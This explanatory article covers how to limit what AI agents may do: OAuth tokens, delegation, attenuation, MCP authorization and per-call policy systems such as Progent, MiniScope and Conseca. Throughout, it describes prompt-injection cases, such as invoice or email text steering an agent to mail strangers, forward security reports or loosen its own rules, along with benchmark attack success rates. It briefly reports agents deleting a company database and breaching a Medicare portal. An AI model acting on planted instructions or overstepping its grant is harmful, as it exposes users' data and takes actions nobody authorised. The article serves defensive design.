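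The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a valid token, and Railway's API accepted it as designed. In the Medicare breach, OpenAI said in an email that its agent had used no account or password, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Medicare had given the agent no permissions that it could have narrowed, but it could repair the weakness in the portal and get better at detecting intruders.

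OpenAI could have limited which websites the agent could contact, as anyone who runs an agent can. This restriction works well for Amara's agent, which needs only her company's documents and mail, but it is much less effective for research on the open web. An agent studying public medical spending has good reason to visit a Medicare statistics portal, so a list of approved websites might well have included it.

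## Credentials that limit what an agent may do

PocketOS lost its database because a token meant for managing web domains also permitted deletions. A company can instead issue a credential that names the user, the agent and one service, permits one kind of operation and expires within minutes. Many online services build such credentials on OAuth, a family of standards that lets a user give a program limited access to her account without giving it her password. With OAuth, a service can easily allow Amara's agent to send mail for the next ten minutes, but it is harder to limit the agent to sending a particular summary to Ben once.

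### How an agent gets a token

OAuth involves four parties. Amara is the user, her agent is the client, the mail server provides the service the agent wants, and an authorization server issues tokens. To get a token for sending mail, the agent goes through these steps:

1. The agent opens Amara's browser at the authorization server's login page. Its request names the agent, the mail server and the scope it wants. It also includes a scrambled version of a random number that only the agent knows.
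2. Amara logs in and approves or refuses the request.
3. If she approves, the authorization server sends her browser back to the agent with a short-lived code.
4. The agent sends the code to the authorization server, along with the original random number. A thief who had copied the code would not have the number.
5. The authorization server checks both and returns an access token.
6. The agent attaches the token to each request it makes to the mail server.

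According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that hosts the Model Context Protocol, the authorization server establishes who is asking and what access they have received. The mail server checks that the token is valid, was meant for this server and covers the operation. It then applies any rules of its own, so it can refuse a request even when the token is valid.

The authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which the agent can use to get new access tokens without asking Amara again. This is useful for long tasks, but the grant can then last longer than the access token's lifetime suggests. An agent with a ten-minute access token and a 90-day refresh token has 90 days of standing access.

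Many access tokens, like the one in PocketOS's file, are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. An OAuth extension called DPoP ties a token to a cryptographic key, so a thief needs both. DPoP doesn't help if an invoice misleads the agent, because the agent legitimately has the token and the key.

### Trading one token for another

The steps above require Amara to be at her browser. Token exchange, the standard in which Jones and colleagues define impersonation and delegation, lets software trade a token it already holds for a different one. Suppose Amara has logged in to the company's invoice program and starts the agent from there. The agent's request to the authorization server can include:

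- a subject token, which shows on whose behalf the agent is asking (Amara)
- an actor token, which shows who will use the new token (the invoice agent)
- an audience, which names the service where the agent will use the new token
- a scope, which names the kinds of operation the agent wants

The actor token is optional, but a request without one can only produce impersonation. The server decides whether to issue a token and how long it will last. It may grant a smaller scope than the agent requested, but it must tell the agent if it does. Amara's own token can also contain a "may_act" field, which names a party allowed to act for her. The server can check the actor token against this field.

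Jones and colleagues point out that if a server doesn't authenticate the software requesting a token, anyone who steals one token can trade it for others.

A request that covers several services can also include more permissions than it seems to. If the agent requests the scopes "read" and "send" for both the document server and the mail server, it is requesting all four combinations, including permission to read Amara's mail. It needs only to read documents and send mail, so it can avoid the excess by making two separate requests, each for one service and one scope.

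### Two tokens for one message

Suppose the agent is ready to mail its summary at 10:00 on 7 December 2026. An impersonating token could contain the following:

```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "sub": "amara",
  "aud": "company-mail",
  "scope": "mail.send",
  "exp": 1796638200
}
```

A delegated token could contain the same fields and one more:

```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "sub": "amara",
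  "aud": "company-mail",
  "scope": "mail.send",
  "exp": 1796638200,
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
}
```

| Field | What it means here |
|---|---|
| iss (issuer) | The company's authorization server issued the token |
| sub (subject) | The token concerns Amara's authority |
| aud (audience) | Only the mail server should accept it |
| scope | It permits sending mail |
| exp (expiry) | It stops working at 10:10, written as seconds since the start of 1970 |
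| act (actor) | The invoice agent is using the token on Amara's behalf |

The authorization server normally signs the whole token, so if the agent changed "mail.send" to something more powerful, the signature would no longer match.

The two tokens permit the same thing. For ten minutes, the agent can send any message to anyone Amara can write to. Neither token mentions Ben or the summary. The "act" field identifies the agent but doesn't limit what the agent can do.

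The first token could still identify the agent if it had a "client_id" field, which names the registered software that requested the token. McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that many organisations use this field to work out who is acting. This method fails when several agents share one registration.

### The overlap of four limits

Ideally, an agent could do something only if its user may do it, the agent itself may do it, the organisation allows it and the task needs it. The agent's effective authority, E, is then the overlap of four sets:

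E = U ∩ A ∩ O ∩ T

Amara can read 12,000 documents (U). Suppose the company has cleared the invoice agent to read 5,000 finance documents (A), of which Amara can read 4,000. A company rule keeps all agents away from contracts under negotiation (O), which removes another 500 and leaves 3,500. The task needs 60 of these (T), so the agent should be able to read only those 60. Without the task limit, it could read about 58 times as many documents as it needs.

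The overlap can also be too small. If the company's rule excluded one of the 60 documents, the agent could read only 59 and would have to report an unmatched invoice or ask for an exception.

The formula only suits work an agent does for a user. A nightly check for overdue invoices has no user, so U doesn't apply. An agent may also need to do things for itself that its user can't, as Hardy's compiler did when it saved its statistics.

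Token exchange supports the first three limits fairly well. The mail server can use "sub" to look up what Amara may do and "act" to look up what the agent may do, and the authorization server can apply the company's rules before it issues a token. These checks aren't automatic, though, and a mail server that reads only the scope ignores both names. McGuinness recommends that services check the pair of names when access is sensitive, but doesn't require it for every request.

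The fourth limit has to be expressed using the scopes that each service defines, and Gmail's scopes, for example, can't restrict an agent to sending one message to Ben. A later OAuth standard, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a client ask for structured details such as a payee and an amount. The request could include Ben's address too, but the mail service would have to define that detail and enforce it.

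### A delegation the user signs

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for outside services to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, and to check who it represents and what that person has permitted. It extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related login standard, to use three tokens.

The first token is the ordinary ID token that a login provider issues to identify a user. The second identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations. The third is a delegation token, which Amara would sign to authorise this agent to act for her. It contains references to the other two tokens, such as their cryptographic fingerprints, so nobody can attach it to a different agent. It can also include an expiry time, limits on the agent, a summary of its goal and an address where a service can check whether Amara has withdrawn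 her permission.

In token exchange, a supplier that receives the agent's token has to trust the authorization server to report correctly what Amara allowed. Under this proposal, the supplier could check Amara's own signature. But Amara would need a signing key, which her software would probably keep for her. The agent must not be able to use that key, or it could sign its own permissions.

Describing an agent's limitations in its credential can also prevent honest mistakes. South and colleagues imagine a text-only agent that helps a doctor with diagnoses through a medical portal. The agent can't watch a specialist's video assessment, so it bases its advice on the written records. If the credential listed this limitation, the portal could prompt a person to review the video.

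The proposal leaves more room to describe the task than a scope does, but someone still has to describe it precisely. South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report", from limits on resources, such as "read this folder". They recommend building on resource limits because software can enforce them more reliably. A language model would turn the user's plain instructions into formal rules for her to review. They acknowledge that the model might misinterpret her without her noticing, and they leave the reliability of this step to future work.

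With OpenID Connect, users might also have to log in separately for each service, and the login provider could see which services their agents use. South and colleagues discuss an alternative called verifiable credentials, signed statements that an agent can show directly to a service, disclosing only the facts the service needs. These offer more privacy, but OpenID Connect has better-tested software for renewing and revoking tokens.

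### When one agent hires another

Suppose five of the invoices are blurred, and Amara's agent uses a scanning agent to read them. The scanning agent needs access to those five documents but not to mail. Narrowing a grant each time an agent passes it on is called attenuation. Either a central server or the agent that holds the token can narrow the grant.

With token exchange, the authorization server issues a new token for the scanning agent. Amara is still the subject, the scanning agent becomes the actor, and the server can record the invoice agent inside the "act" field as an earlier actor:

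```
"act": {
  "sub": "scan-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
}
```

The inner name serves only as a record. Jones and colleagues require services to ignore earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a request. Under the standard, a document server that distrusts the invoice agent therefore can't refuse the scanning agent's request on the grounds that the invoice agent delegated the task to it.

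The standard also allows the authorization server to narrow the new token's access but doesn't require it. South's white paper for the OpenID Foundation lists unsolved problems, including chains of agents with no clear way to narrow their access.

Macaroons, which researchers at Google introduced in 2014, let the holder narrow a token without contacting a server. The document server keeps a secret key, K. It computes a tag for each token with HMAC, a function that combines a key with some text. Someone who has the key can easily compute the tag, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the tag to the key. The first tag is

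t₀ = HMAC(K, token identifier)

To add the condition c₁, "only these five documents", the invoice agent uses the old tag as the key for a new one:

t₁ = HMAC(t₀, c₁)

It gives the scanning agent the identifier, the condition and t₁, but keeps t₀. The scanning agent can add another condition in the same way, but it can't remove the first one, because that would require t₀. When the document server receives the token, it recomputes the tags from K and checks every condition.

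Biscuits, a later design, use digital signatures instead of a shared secret. Each holder adds conditions in a signed block, and any service with the issuer's public key can verify the whole token.

| | Central server | Macaroon | Biscuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay when an agent hires another | One request to the server | Almost none | Almost none |
| Who can verify the token | Any service that trusts the server | A service that has the secret key, or asks one that does | Any service that has the public key |
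| How to revoke it early | Services ask the server or receive a notice | Services check a list of revoked tokens | Services check a list, which can name a single block and so cancel one branch |

Delay will seldom be the deciding factor for AI agents. If each exchange took 50 milliseconds, three would add 0.15 seconds, while a language model often takes several seconds per step. Reliability matters more, because agents can't delegate to one another while the authorization server is down. But since every exchange goes through the server, it can also refuse or record each one. A company with a single login system should probably accept the dependence to get that control. Biscuits make more sense when the agents belong to several companies that share no server.

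Whichever method a company uses to narrow tokens, an agent with a bearer token can skip that step and hand over its own token. Tying tokens to keys makes this harder.

Attenuation also doesn't correct an initial grant that was too broad. Zhou and Zhang describe a research system that selects a scope by comparing its meaning with the task's, then uses macaroons to stop later recipients from widening it. If such a system gave Amara's agent access to 3,500 documents, the macaroons would stop agents further down the chain from getting access to more, but they wouldn't remove access to the 3,440 documents the task didn't need.

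### Two agents and one purchase

Attenuation limits each agent's permissions to those of the agent that delegated to it, so it can fail to limit what several agents do together. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that may buy one item and delegates to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one, so that together they could buy two.

Suppose Amara asks for a $400 scanner. Her agent sends the two purchasing agents to different shops, and each finds a suitable scanner and buys it. The company has spent $800, and with ten purchasing agents it could have spent $4,000, even though every token was valid and no agent exceeded its own limit.

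The usual remedy is a shared counter that starts at one. Each agent must reserve a purchase before placing an order, and the counter must check what is left and make the reservation in one indivisible step, so that the second agent finds nothing left. If these were separate steps, both agents could see that one purchase remained before either had reserved it.

A limit on how many times a token works is simpler but easier to get wrong. Two single-use tokens still permit two purchases. If both agents share one single-use token, the shops need a way to check whether it has already been used, which two unrelated shops usually don't have. The limit has to apply to Amara's whole request, and whatever enforces it has to check every purchase. Here the company could avoid the problem by letting only Amara's own agent buy. The purchasing agents would just search, which doesn't require permission to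 spend money.

Retries can break the limit even when there is only one agent. If the shop accepts an order but its reply gets lost, the agent may order again. When a conventional program resends the same request, the shop can prevent a duplicate order by giving each order an identifier and ignoring repeats. But Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may make a new plan after the failure, perhaps splitting the order or switching to another tool, so the second attempt doesn't have the same identifier.

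The counter should therefore keep the purchase reserved until someone learns what happened to the first order. Amara may have to wait for her scanner while her agent checks with the shop. If the counter released the reservation after a few minutes, she might receive two scanners.

### Cancelling a request already sent

Suppose the agent orders the scanner at 10:03, and the connection fails before the shop replies. At 10:04 Amara decides she doesn't want it and revokes the grant. The agent can't try again, but the shop may already have accepted the order. Revoking the grant doesn't cancel that order, so someone has to check with the shop and, if necessary, cancel it or return the scanner.

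Some actions, such as emailing a contract to a stranger, can't be undone even by revoking the agent's credential. If the agent had only read the contract, revocation would stop it from reading further, but the agent would keep whatever it had saved.

Revocation may also take time to stop new requests. A service that checks a signed token without contacting the issuer cannot detect that Amara has revoked it. If the token lasts ten minutes and the agent reads a document every second, the agent could read up to 600 more documents after she revokes the token. A one-minute token would limit that to 60, but the agent would need 480 tokens over an eight-hour day instead of 48.

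A service can close most of this gap by checking the token with the authorization server at every request, although it then stops working whenever that server is down. The authorization server can also send services a signal when someone revokes a grant, and the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework provides a common format for these signals. They can arrive within seconds, but only services that have signed up receive them, and a service might lose a signal or fail to act on it. A short expiry time is therefore still a useful fallback.

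Token exchange makes revocation harder, because the new token doesn't depend on the old one. Jones and colleagues say that it may be desirable to pass a revocation on to the new token, but that the protocol doesn't do this. In their example of delegation, the new token expires 59 minutes after the user's original token. A cautious authorization server would not let a new token outlast the one it came from. It would also record which tokens came from which, so that cancelling Amara's grant also stopped the scanning agent.

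If Ben had separately authorized the same scanning agent, Amara's cancellation shouldn't interrupt his work. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a research system that maps who has delegated to whom. When someone withdraws a grant, a shared agent stays available as long as at least one independent grant still reaches it. For documents, the company would also need to limit the agent to Ben's permissions.

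### Published standards and drafts in late 2026

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical rules, publishes the OAuth 2.0 and token exchange standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), through which many agents reach their tools, has a separate specification published by its own project. Its token rules are in *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), part of the revision of 28 July 2026. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, described that revision as current in September, and it appears to be still in force in December.

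Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) calls MCP the industry standard and puts downloads of its software development kits at more than 400 million a month. That figure doesn't show how many servers use MCP's authorization rules, which are optional. Under MCP, programs that run on the user's computer and communicate directly with the agent should get their credentials from their environment, which may already contain a powerful token.

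If a server follows the rules, the agent must name that server when it requests a token. The server must reject tokens meant for other servers and must not pass the agent's token on to other services. A dishonest tool server therefore can't use a token it receives from Amara's agent at the company's bank.

MCP also lets an agent start with little access and ask for more. The Agentic AI Foundation connects this to long tasks, which may need further privileges as new information turns up. If the agent's token lacks a necessary scope, the server should refuse the request and name the missing scope, and the agent can then ask Amara for a new token. The new request should include the scopes the agent has requested before, so access only accumulates. An agent that needed permission to edit a supplier record at 10:00 will normally ask for it again at 11:00, when it only needs to send mail.

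MCP's list of the standards it builds on doesn't include token exchange. *MCP’s Auth Hardening*, the security company Tigera's pre-release review of the revision, argues that the specification still doesn't cover agent identity, delegation or checks on individual requests. Companies can add them, but one company's method may not work with another's.

Several IETF proposals are meant to fill this gap, and their standing varies greatly. Anyone can submit an individual draft, which lapses after six months unless a newer version replaces it. A working group can adopt a draft and develop it, but the draft is not yet a standard. One of the OAuth working group's drafts, ID-JAG, lets a company's login provider vouch for a user to another organisation's authorization server. *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (Raj, 2026) reports that an MCP extension released in June already uses ID-JAG.

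The individual drafts deal more directly with chains of agents. McGuinness proposes adding an issuer to each agent's name, so that two companies' "invoice-agents" aren't mistaken for each other, and adding a label for the kind of actor, such as an AI agent. Mora sets out the vocabulary for those labels. Prasad (2026) proposes standard ways to record a chain of actors, and a later version of that draft in the IETF's archive includes options in which each actor signs its own step. Without signatures, an earlier name in the "act" field is only as trustworthy as the server that put it there. A companion to McGuinness's draft, also in the IETF's archive, covers such proofs too.

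| Document | Standing | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0; token exchange | IETF standards | Published |
| MCP authorization | The MCP project's own specification | Published 28 July 2026; optional |
| OAuth 2.1; ID-JAG; identity chaining; transaction tokens | IETF working-group drafts | In development in mid-2026 |
| OAuth Actor Profile | Individual draft | April version expired on 1 November 2026 |
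| Actor proofs | Individual draft | July version expires on 5 January 2027 |
| Actor chains | Individual draft | First version expired on 2 November 2026; a second followed |
| Entity profiles | Individual draft | Second version expired on 17 October 2026 |

An expired draft hasn't necessarily been abandoned, since its author can publish a replacement later. But a company that builds on one of these drafts should expect to change its software. If adopted, the Actor Profile would standardise how a token names Amara and her agent, but McGuinness deliberately leaves each organisation to decide, as it does now, whether that agent may act for her.

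## Rules checked at each action

A program placed between the agent and the mail system can limit Amara's agent to one message to Ben, which a token for sending mail can't do. The program checks each request against a written rule before the request reaches the mail system. The rule can restrict the recipient, the attachments or anything else in the request, so the company doesn't have to wait for its mail service to offer a narrower scope.

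### Roles, attributes and tasks

In role-based access control, an administrator gives everyone who does the same job a role, which is a named set of permissions such as "accounts clerk". *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng et al., 2025) describes a hierarchical version in which a higher role inherits the permissions of the roles below it, so a finance manager's role would include everything a clerk's role permits.

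Amara's role has to cover everything she does at work, so it is far too broad for an agent with one task. The company could create a narrower "invoice matcher" role, but that role would cover every month's invoices and stay in force between jobs. A new role for each task would be narrower still, but if ten clerks each gave an agent five tasks a day, the company would need 50 new roles a day.

Attribute-based access control decides whether to allow an action using facts about the requester, the resource and the circumstances. For example, a rule might let an agent read any November invoice or purchase order involving a supplier its user handles. This rule doesn't require a list of documents, but it does depend on correct labels, so the agent couldn't read an invoice that a colleague had filed as correspondence.

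Task-based access control grants permissions for a specific task. The agent's permissions begin when Amara assigns the matching and end when the agent sends the summary. This approach fits an agent best, but the initial list will leave out any permissions Amara didn't foresee the agent needing.

The table compares the options for Amara's agent. The counts of 2,400 and 75 are invented.

| Rule based on | Documents the agent can read | Who it can write to | When access ends |
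|---|---|---|---|
| Amara's role | 12,000 | Anyone | When Amara changes jobs |
| An "invoice matcher" role | 2,400 | Anyone | When an administrator removes the role |
| Attributes | 75 | Finance colleagues | When the facts no longer match |
| The task | 60 | Ben, once | When the agent sends the summary |

A company can combine them. The role can set the outer limit, attributes can express company policy, and the task can narrow what remains.

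### A rule that permits mail only to Ben

The check goes between the language model's request for a tool and the moment the surrounding program runs it. A rule for Amara's agent could look like this:

```
allow send_mail
  when to  == ["ben@company.example"]
   and cc  == []
   and bcc == []
otherwise block, and reply
  "You may only write to Ben."
```

If text in an invoice leads the agent to write to an outside address, the comparison fails and the message isn't sent. No language model takes part in the comparison, so clever wording can't change the result. Without the lines about copies, the agent could write to Ben and copy in a stranger. The rule checks each call separately, so it would allow 500 messages to Ben. Limiting the agent to one message also requires a counter.

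*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a working check of this kind for coding agents. It runs on Pi, an open-source toolkit that signals each tool call before running it. CapScope can then cancel the call and tell the model why. It also limits the agent's access for the whole task, and sets this limit before the agent has read any project files or tool results, so no attacker's text can have influenced the agent by then. If the agent delegates part of the work, the helper's access must stay within that limit.

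Many developers would have to add such a check themselves. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited three common toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but the audit found no default check on whether each call is authorised given its actual inputs. An agent with the mail tool could therefore email anyone.

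Least privilege can apply to more than inputs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also considers which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs a tool, how much data it returns and what a helper agent receives. For example, a mail search could return only the missing order number, keeping the rest of the email from the model.

### Progent

Nobody at Amara's company will write new rules for every request. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write them and conventional software enforce them. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on its inputs. When the agent makes a call, Progent does the following:

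1. It collects the rules for that tool.
2. It tests the "forbid" rules and blocks the call if one matches.
3. It tests the "allow" rules and runs the call if one matches.
4. It blocks the call if no rule matches.

When a rule blocks an action, the agent normally receives an explanation and carries on with the task. A rule can instead stop the agent or ask the user what to do.

The language model writes the initial rules from Amara's request and the list of tools, before the agent opens any invoices. After each tool call, a model decides whether the rules may need to change. It decides this without seeing the call's result, which might contain an attacker's text. If it decides the rules may need to change, a model reads the result and proposes new ones.

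An attacker may have influenced that proposal, so Progent compares it with the current rules. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that the current policy P allows, and P′ the proposed policy. Progent adopts P′ automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, to look for a call that the new policy allows and the old one doesn't. If there is one, the change is an expansion and needs approval. Replacing Ben's address with a stranger's therefore counts as an expansion, even though the agent could still write to only one person.

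In Amara's case, the initial rules might cover the invoices, the purchase orders and mail to Ben. When the agent finds an invoice with no order number, the model might propose searching that supplier's old emails, which needs approval. Once the search finds the number, the model can remove the search permission without approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on two sets of simulated tasks. AgentDojo covers banking, Slack messages, travel and office work, and plants attackers' instructions in the data that tools return. ASB has ten scenarios and five attack templates. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

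| Setup | AgentDojo | ASB |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9 | 70.3 |
| Initial rules, never updated | 2.5 | – |
| Rules updated, every expansion approved | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| A careful person reviews the rules | 0 | – |
| Rules written by hand | – | 0 |

The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it. Allowing rule updates improved both security and task completion compared with keeping the initial rules.

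Progent's main guarantee is that an agent's permissions can't grow without approval, but its headline results of 1.0% and 3.9% don't depend on that guarantee. In those tests the software approved every expansion, so the solver's comparison never stopped anything. The protection came from the language model writing narrow rules and the software enforcing them. This is encouraging for a company that expects its staff to click "approve" without reading, but it also means the results depend on the model's judgment more than one would expect from the guarantee.

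*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's result might lead Progent to relax its rules. Shi and colleagues planted text that told the rule-writing model to permit every tool. Even with automatic approval, this raised the attackers' success rate only slightly.

Shi and colleagues excluded from their tests two tasks in which planted text persuades the agent to choose a different hotel. They argue that an attacker who controls the information could simply change it, and that even a person couldn't tell. The 1.0% therefore doesn't cover a similar attack in which text in an invoice persuades Amara's agent to report a wrong total as correct. Progent can't prevent that attack, because every call the agent makes is permitted.

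GPT-4o is also an old model. Without any defence, only 6.8% of the attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4, and Progent reduced this to 0.5%. The proportional reduction is similar to that for GPT-4o, but the reduction in percentage points is much smaller.

Checking a tool call against the rules takes little computing, but writing and updating the rules takes extra calls to a language model. For a task with ten tool calls, Progent needs 11 to 21 extra model calls: one to write the initial rules, ten to decide whether to update them, and up to ten to propose updates. People have less to do, since only 6% of proposed updates were expansions.

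### MiniScope

Progent's rules can restrict who the recipient is, but they depend on a language model selecting the right ones. MiniScope instead calculates permissions from published information, though its limits are coarser.

Zhu and colleagues' MiniScope builds a hierarchy of scopes from each service's own list of the operations each scope permits. It places scope X below scope Y if Y permits everything that X permits. The resulting hierarchy can differ from what the scope names suggest. In Outlook, for example, Mail.Read isn't a narrower form of Mail.ReadWrite, because according to Microsoft's published list it permits at least one operation that Mail.ReadWrite doesn't.

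The agent submits a plan, which lists the calls it intends to make. MiniScope then looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers them all. For each scope v, let x(v) be 1 if MiniScope selects it and 0 if not, and let cost(v) be the number of operations it permits. MiniScope minimises

Σ cost(v) · x(v)

on the condition that at least one selected scope covers each call in the plan. Problems of this form are called integer linear programs, and standard software solves small ones quickly.

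Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately can permit more operations than picking scopes for the whole plan. Suppose a plan has to list invoices and download one. Scope X permits five operations, including listing, scope Y permits six others, including downloading, and scope Z permits eight, including both. Picking call by call gives X and Y, which together permit 11 operations, while Z alone permits eight. Such choices are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations can each be authorised by more than one route through the hierarchy.

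If the agent's plan needs scopes the agent doesn't have, MiniScope asks the user to grant them. It then checks each call against the granted scopes and adds the user's real credentials only after the call passes, so the agent never holds them. Suppose an email contains an instruction to delete the message after replying. The new plan requires permission to delete, so the user sees an unexpected request and can refuse it.

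Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten real services, including Gmail, Slack, Dropbox and Zoom, using requests written by language models. They compared the scopes MiniScope chose with those chosen by language models given the plan and the same list of scopes. The proprietary models found the smallest set 70–83% of the time, and the open models 20–34%. For tasks across several services, GPT-5's choices permitted on average 1.12 times as many operations as MiniScope's, and Qwen3-30B's permitted 2.19 times as many.

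MiniScope was also much faster and cheaper than asking a language model to choose the scopes. It increased the average time for tasks across several services from 4.91 seconds to 5.23, not counting the time users spent on confirmations. Using the language model took 20.50 seconds in all and added about $0.063 per request.

The paper also adds to the evidence that agents get more access than they need. Zhu and colleagues compared the permissions that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested in 2025 with those their advertised functions required, and found that six connectors requested too much. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 operations but needed only 32. Its Notion connector requested 32 and needed 13, and Claude's connector for Google's file storage requested 45 and needed 27.

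Zhu and colleagues didn't measure how many attacks MiniScope stops or how many tasks agents complete with it. MiniScope also doesn't restrict what an agent does within a scope the user has granted. Once the user has granted permission to send mail, text in an invoice can still lead the agent to send the message to a stranger instead of Ben. Zhu and colleagues suggest extending MiniScope to read the recipient from the plan, but worry that users would tire of approving such detailed permissions.

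A task may also have no single smallest set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, analysed the published permission tables for Microsoft Graph, which gives access to Microsoft's business services, and for Google's APIs. A grant is minimal if no other grant that is enough for the task permits only part of what it permits. Xu found two or more minimal grants for 29.8–33.3% of Graph tasks, depending on how the agent logs in, and for 3.2% of Google tasks. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so such cases may be more or less common in real use.

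For example, either of two scopes lets an agent read the description of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. One permits 286 operations, some of which change data. The other permits 565 operations across more services, all read-only. MiniScope's cost formula would select the first because it permits fewer operations. A company that worries more about damage than about leaks should choose the second. Xu recommends showing both to whoever approves the grant.

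### Rules written without reading the attacker's text

Progent's rule-writing model eventually reads material that an attacker may have written. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) avoids this with a system called Conseca, in which a language model writes the rules using only the user's request and information the developer has chosen to trust. In the prototype, the trusted information included the user's name, the date, her email addresses and categories, and the names of her files and folders, but not the contents of her emails or files.

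In one example, Alice asks an agent to answer urgent work emails. The rules let it send mail only as Alice, only to addresses at her company and only with "urgent" in the subject line, and they forbid it from deleting anything. Each rule has a written reason, so a person can check whether the rule makes sense for the task.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested an agent on 20 office tasks, five times each. On average it completed 14.0 tasks with no rules, 12.0 with Conseca, and 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion. That fixed policy failed to stop inappropriate actions. A fixed policy that forbade all changes stopped such actions, but the agent completed no tasks under it.

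The researchers planted an email that asked for messages about security flaws, and forwarding them was the inappropriate action. The unrestricted agent forwarded them even when its user had only asked it to sort her mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had told the agent to carry out the tasks in her urgent emails. This result is promising, but it comes from one planted request in a small experiment with an old model, Gemini 1.5 Pro.

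Keeping the rule-writer away from untrusted text limits what it can foresee. If Amara asks her agent to do whatever Ben's latest email requests, Conseca has to write the rules without knowing what the email says. The developer can also mistakenly trust text that an attacker controls. For example, a developer might trust file names, but if the company saves attachments under the names that suppliers gave them, a supplier could put an instruction in one. Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that even an email address is long enough to contain an instruction.

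### The plan must fit the grant, and so must the controls

Zhou and Zhang's November 2026 survey sets out two conditions that help to compare these systems. One is A(π) ⊆ G, the requirement described earlier that the grant cover everything the plan needs. MiniScope calculates the smallest permissions for whatever plan the agent submits. It doesn't help the agent meet this condition by choosing a better plan, even if another plan would need no new access.

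Least privilege therefore also applies to the choice of plan. Sometimes no plan is clearly better. For example, one plan may read sensitive salary records inside the company, while another sends less sensitive data outside it. Zhou and Zhang suggest keeping both as options and stating what each would expose.

The other condition concerns the controls that enforce a policy:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

| Symbol | Meaning | In Amara's case |
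|---|---|---|
| P | The approved policy | "Mail this summary to Ben" |
| M(P) | The credentials and checks that enforce it | A token for sending mail |
| E(M(P)) | Everything those controls let happen | Any message to anyone |
| α | A translation of those effects into the policy's terms | The content, recipient and number of each message |
| ⟦P⟧ | Everything the policy permits | This summary, to Ben, once |

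Suppose Amara has read the summary and approved sending it to Ben. A general token for sending mail isn't limited to that summary or to Ben. It would also let the agent mail a contract to a stranger, so the condition fails.

The earlier rule would limit the recipient to Ben, but the agent could still send him a different text. The check could compare the message with the summary Amara approved, and a counter could stop the agent from sending it twice. With all three in place, the condition holds, provided the agent can't take the token and contact the mail server directly.

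A company can also satisfy the condition by blocking every action, as Tsai and Bagdasarian's strictest policy nearly did. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore recommends measuring wrongly refused actions, delay and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

### Exploring before asking for more

Zhou and Zhang suggest giving an agent access in stages. The agent first gets limited permission to explore, then looks for a plan that stays within that permission, and asks for more only if it finds none.

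Amara's agent could start with access to the 60 documents and no permission to send anything. After reading them, it can report that 29 invoices match and one lacks an order number, and ask to search that supplier's emails from the last three months. That request is much easier to judge than a request at the start for access to her whole mailbox. Once the agent has the number, it gives up its permission to search and asks to send the summary.

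Requesting permissions one step at a time could leave the agent with more access than requesting them for the whole job at once, because the best scope for one step may be a poor choice for the whole job. Xu's analysis suggests this is rare. Both approaches led to the same minimum in 98.8–99.5% of 23,448 generated Google workflows.

The agent must not treat information it finds as permission to exceed its grant. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that settles a choice within the grant from a decision to expand the grant. The agent can get Ben's address from the staff directory because Amara has already chosen Ben as the recipient. An invoice may include a request to send a copy to the supplier, but that would add a new recipient, and the supplier has no authority to add one.

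The software needs to check who gave an answer and whether that person may decide, even if it restricts the answer's format. For example, a company might let the agent accept only "yes" or "no" when it looks for approval to release a document. One word can't contain a complicated attack, but a "yes" in the wrong person's email could still lead the agent to release the document.

### From reading to sending

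An agent can follow every rule about individual calls and still leak data. Suppose Amara's agent may read one supplier's contract to check a price and may email another supplier about a missing invoice. If it pastes the contract into that email, the document system allows the read and the mail rule allows the email. Permission to read the contract didn't include permission to share it, but each rule checks only one of the two actions.

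One remedy is to forbid certain combinations of actions. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a grant as S = (R, A, D, X), where R is the set of permitted resources, A the permitted kinds of action, D the permitted classes of data, and X the pairs of actions that the agent may not combine. When one agent delegates to another, the software keeps only the resources, kinds of action and classes of data that both grants permit, and it keeps every pair that either grant forbids, so delegation never removes a restriction.

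For Amara's agent, X could contain the pair "read a contract" and "send mail outside the company". This prevents the leak, but it also stops the agent from sending a harmless question about an invoice after it has read any contract. The rule's effect depends on how finely the company divides actions. If it treated all mail as one kind of action, the same rule would block the summary to Ben.

### How CaMeL tracks data

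A more precise remedy is to follow the data itself. CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, separates the model that plans from the material an attacker may have written. The planning model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which for Amara might look like this:

```
invoices = read_folder("november-invoices")
orders   = read_folder("november-orders")
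summary  = compare(invoices, orders)
send_mail(to="ben", body=summary)
```

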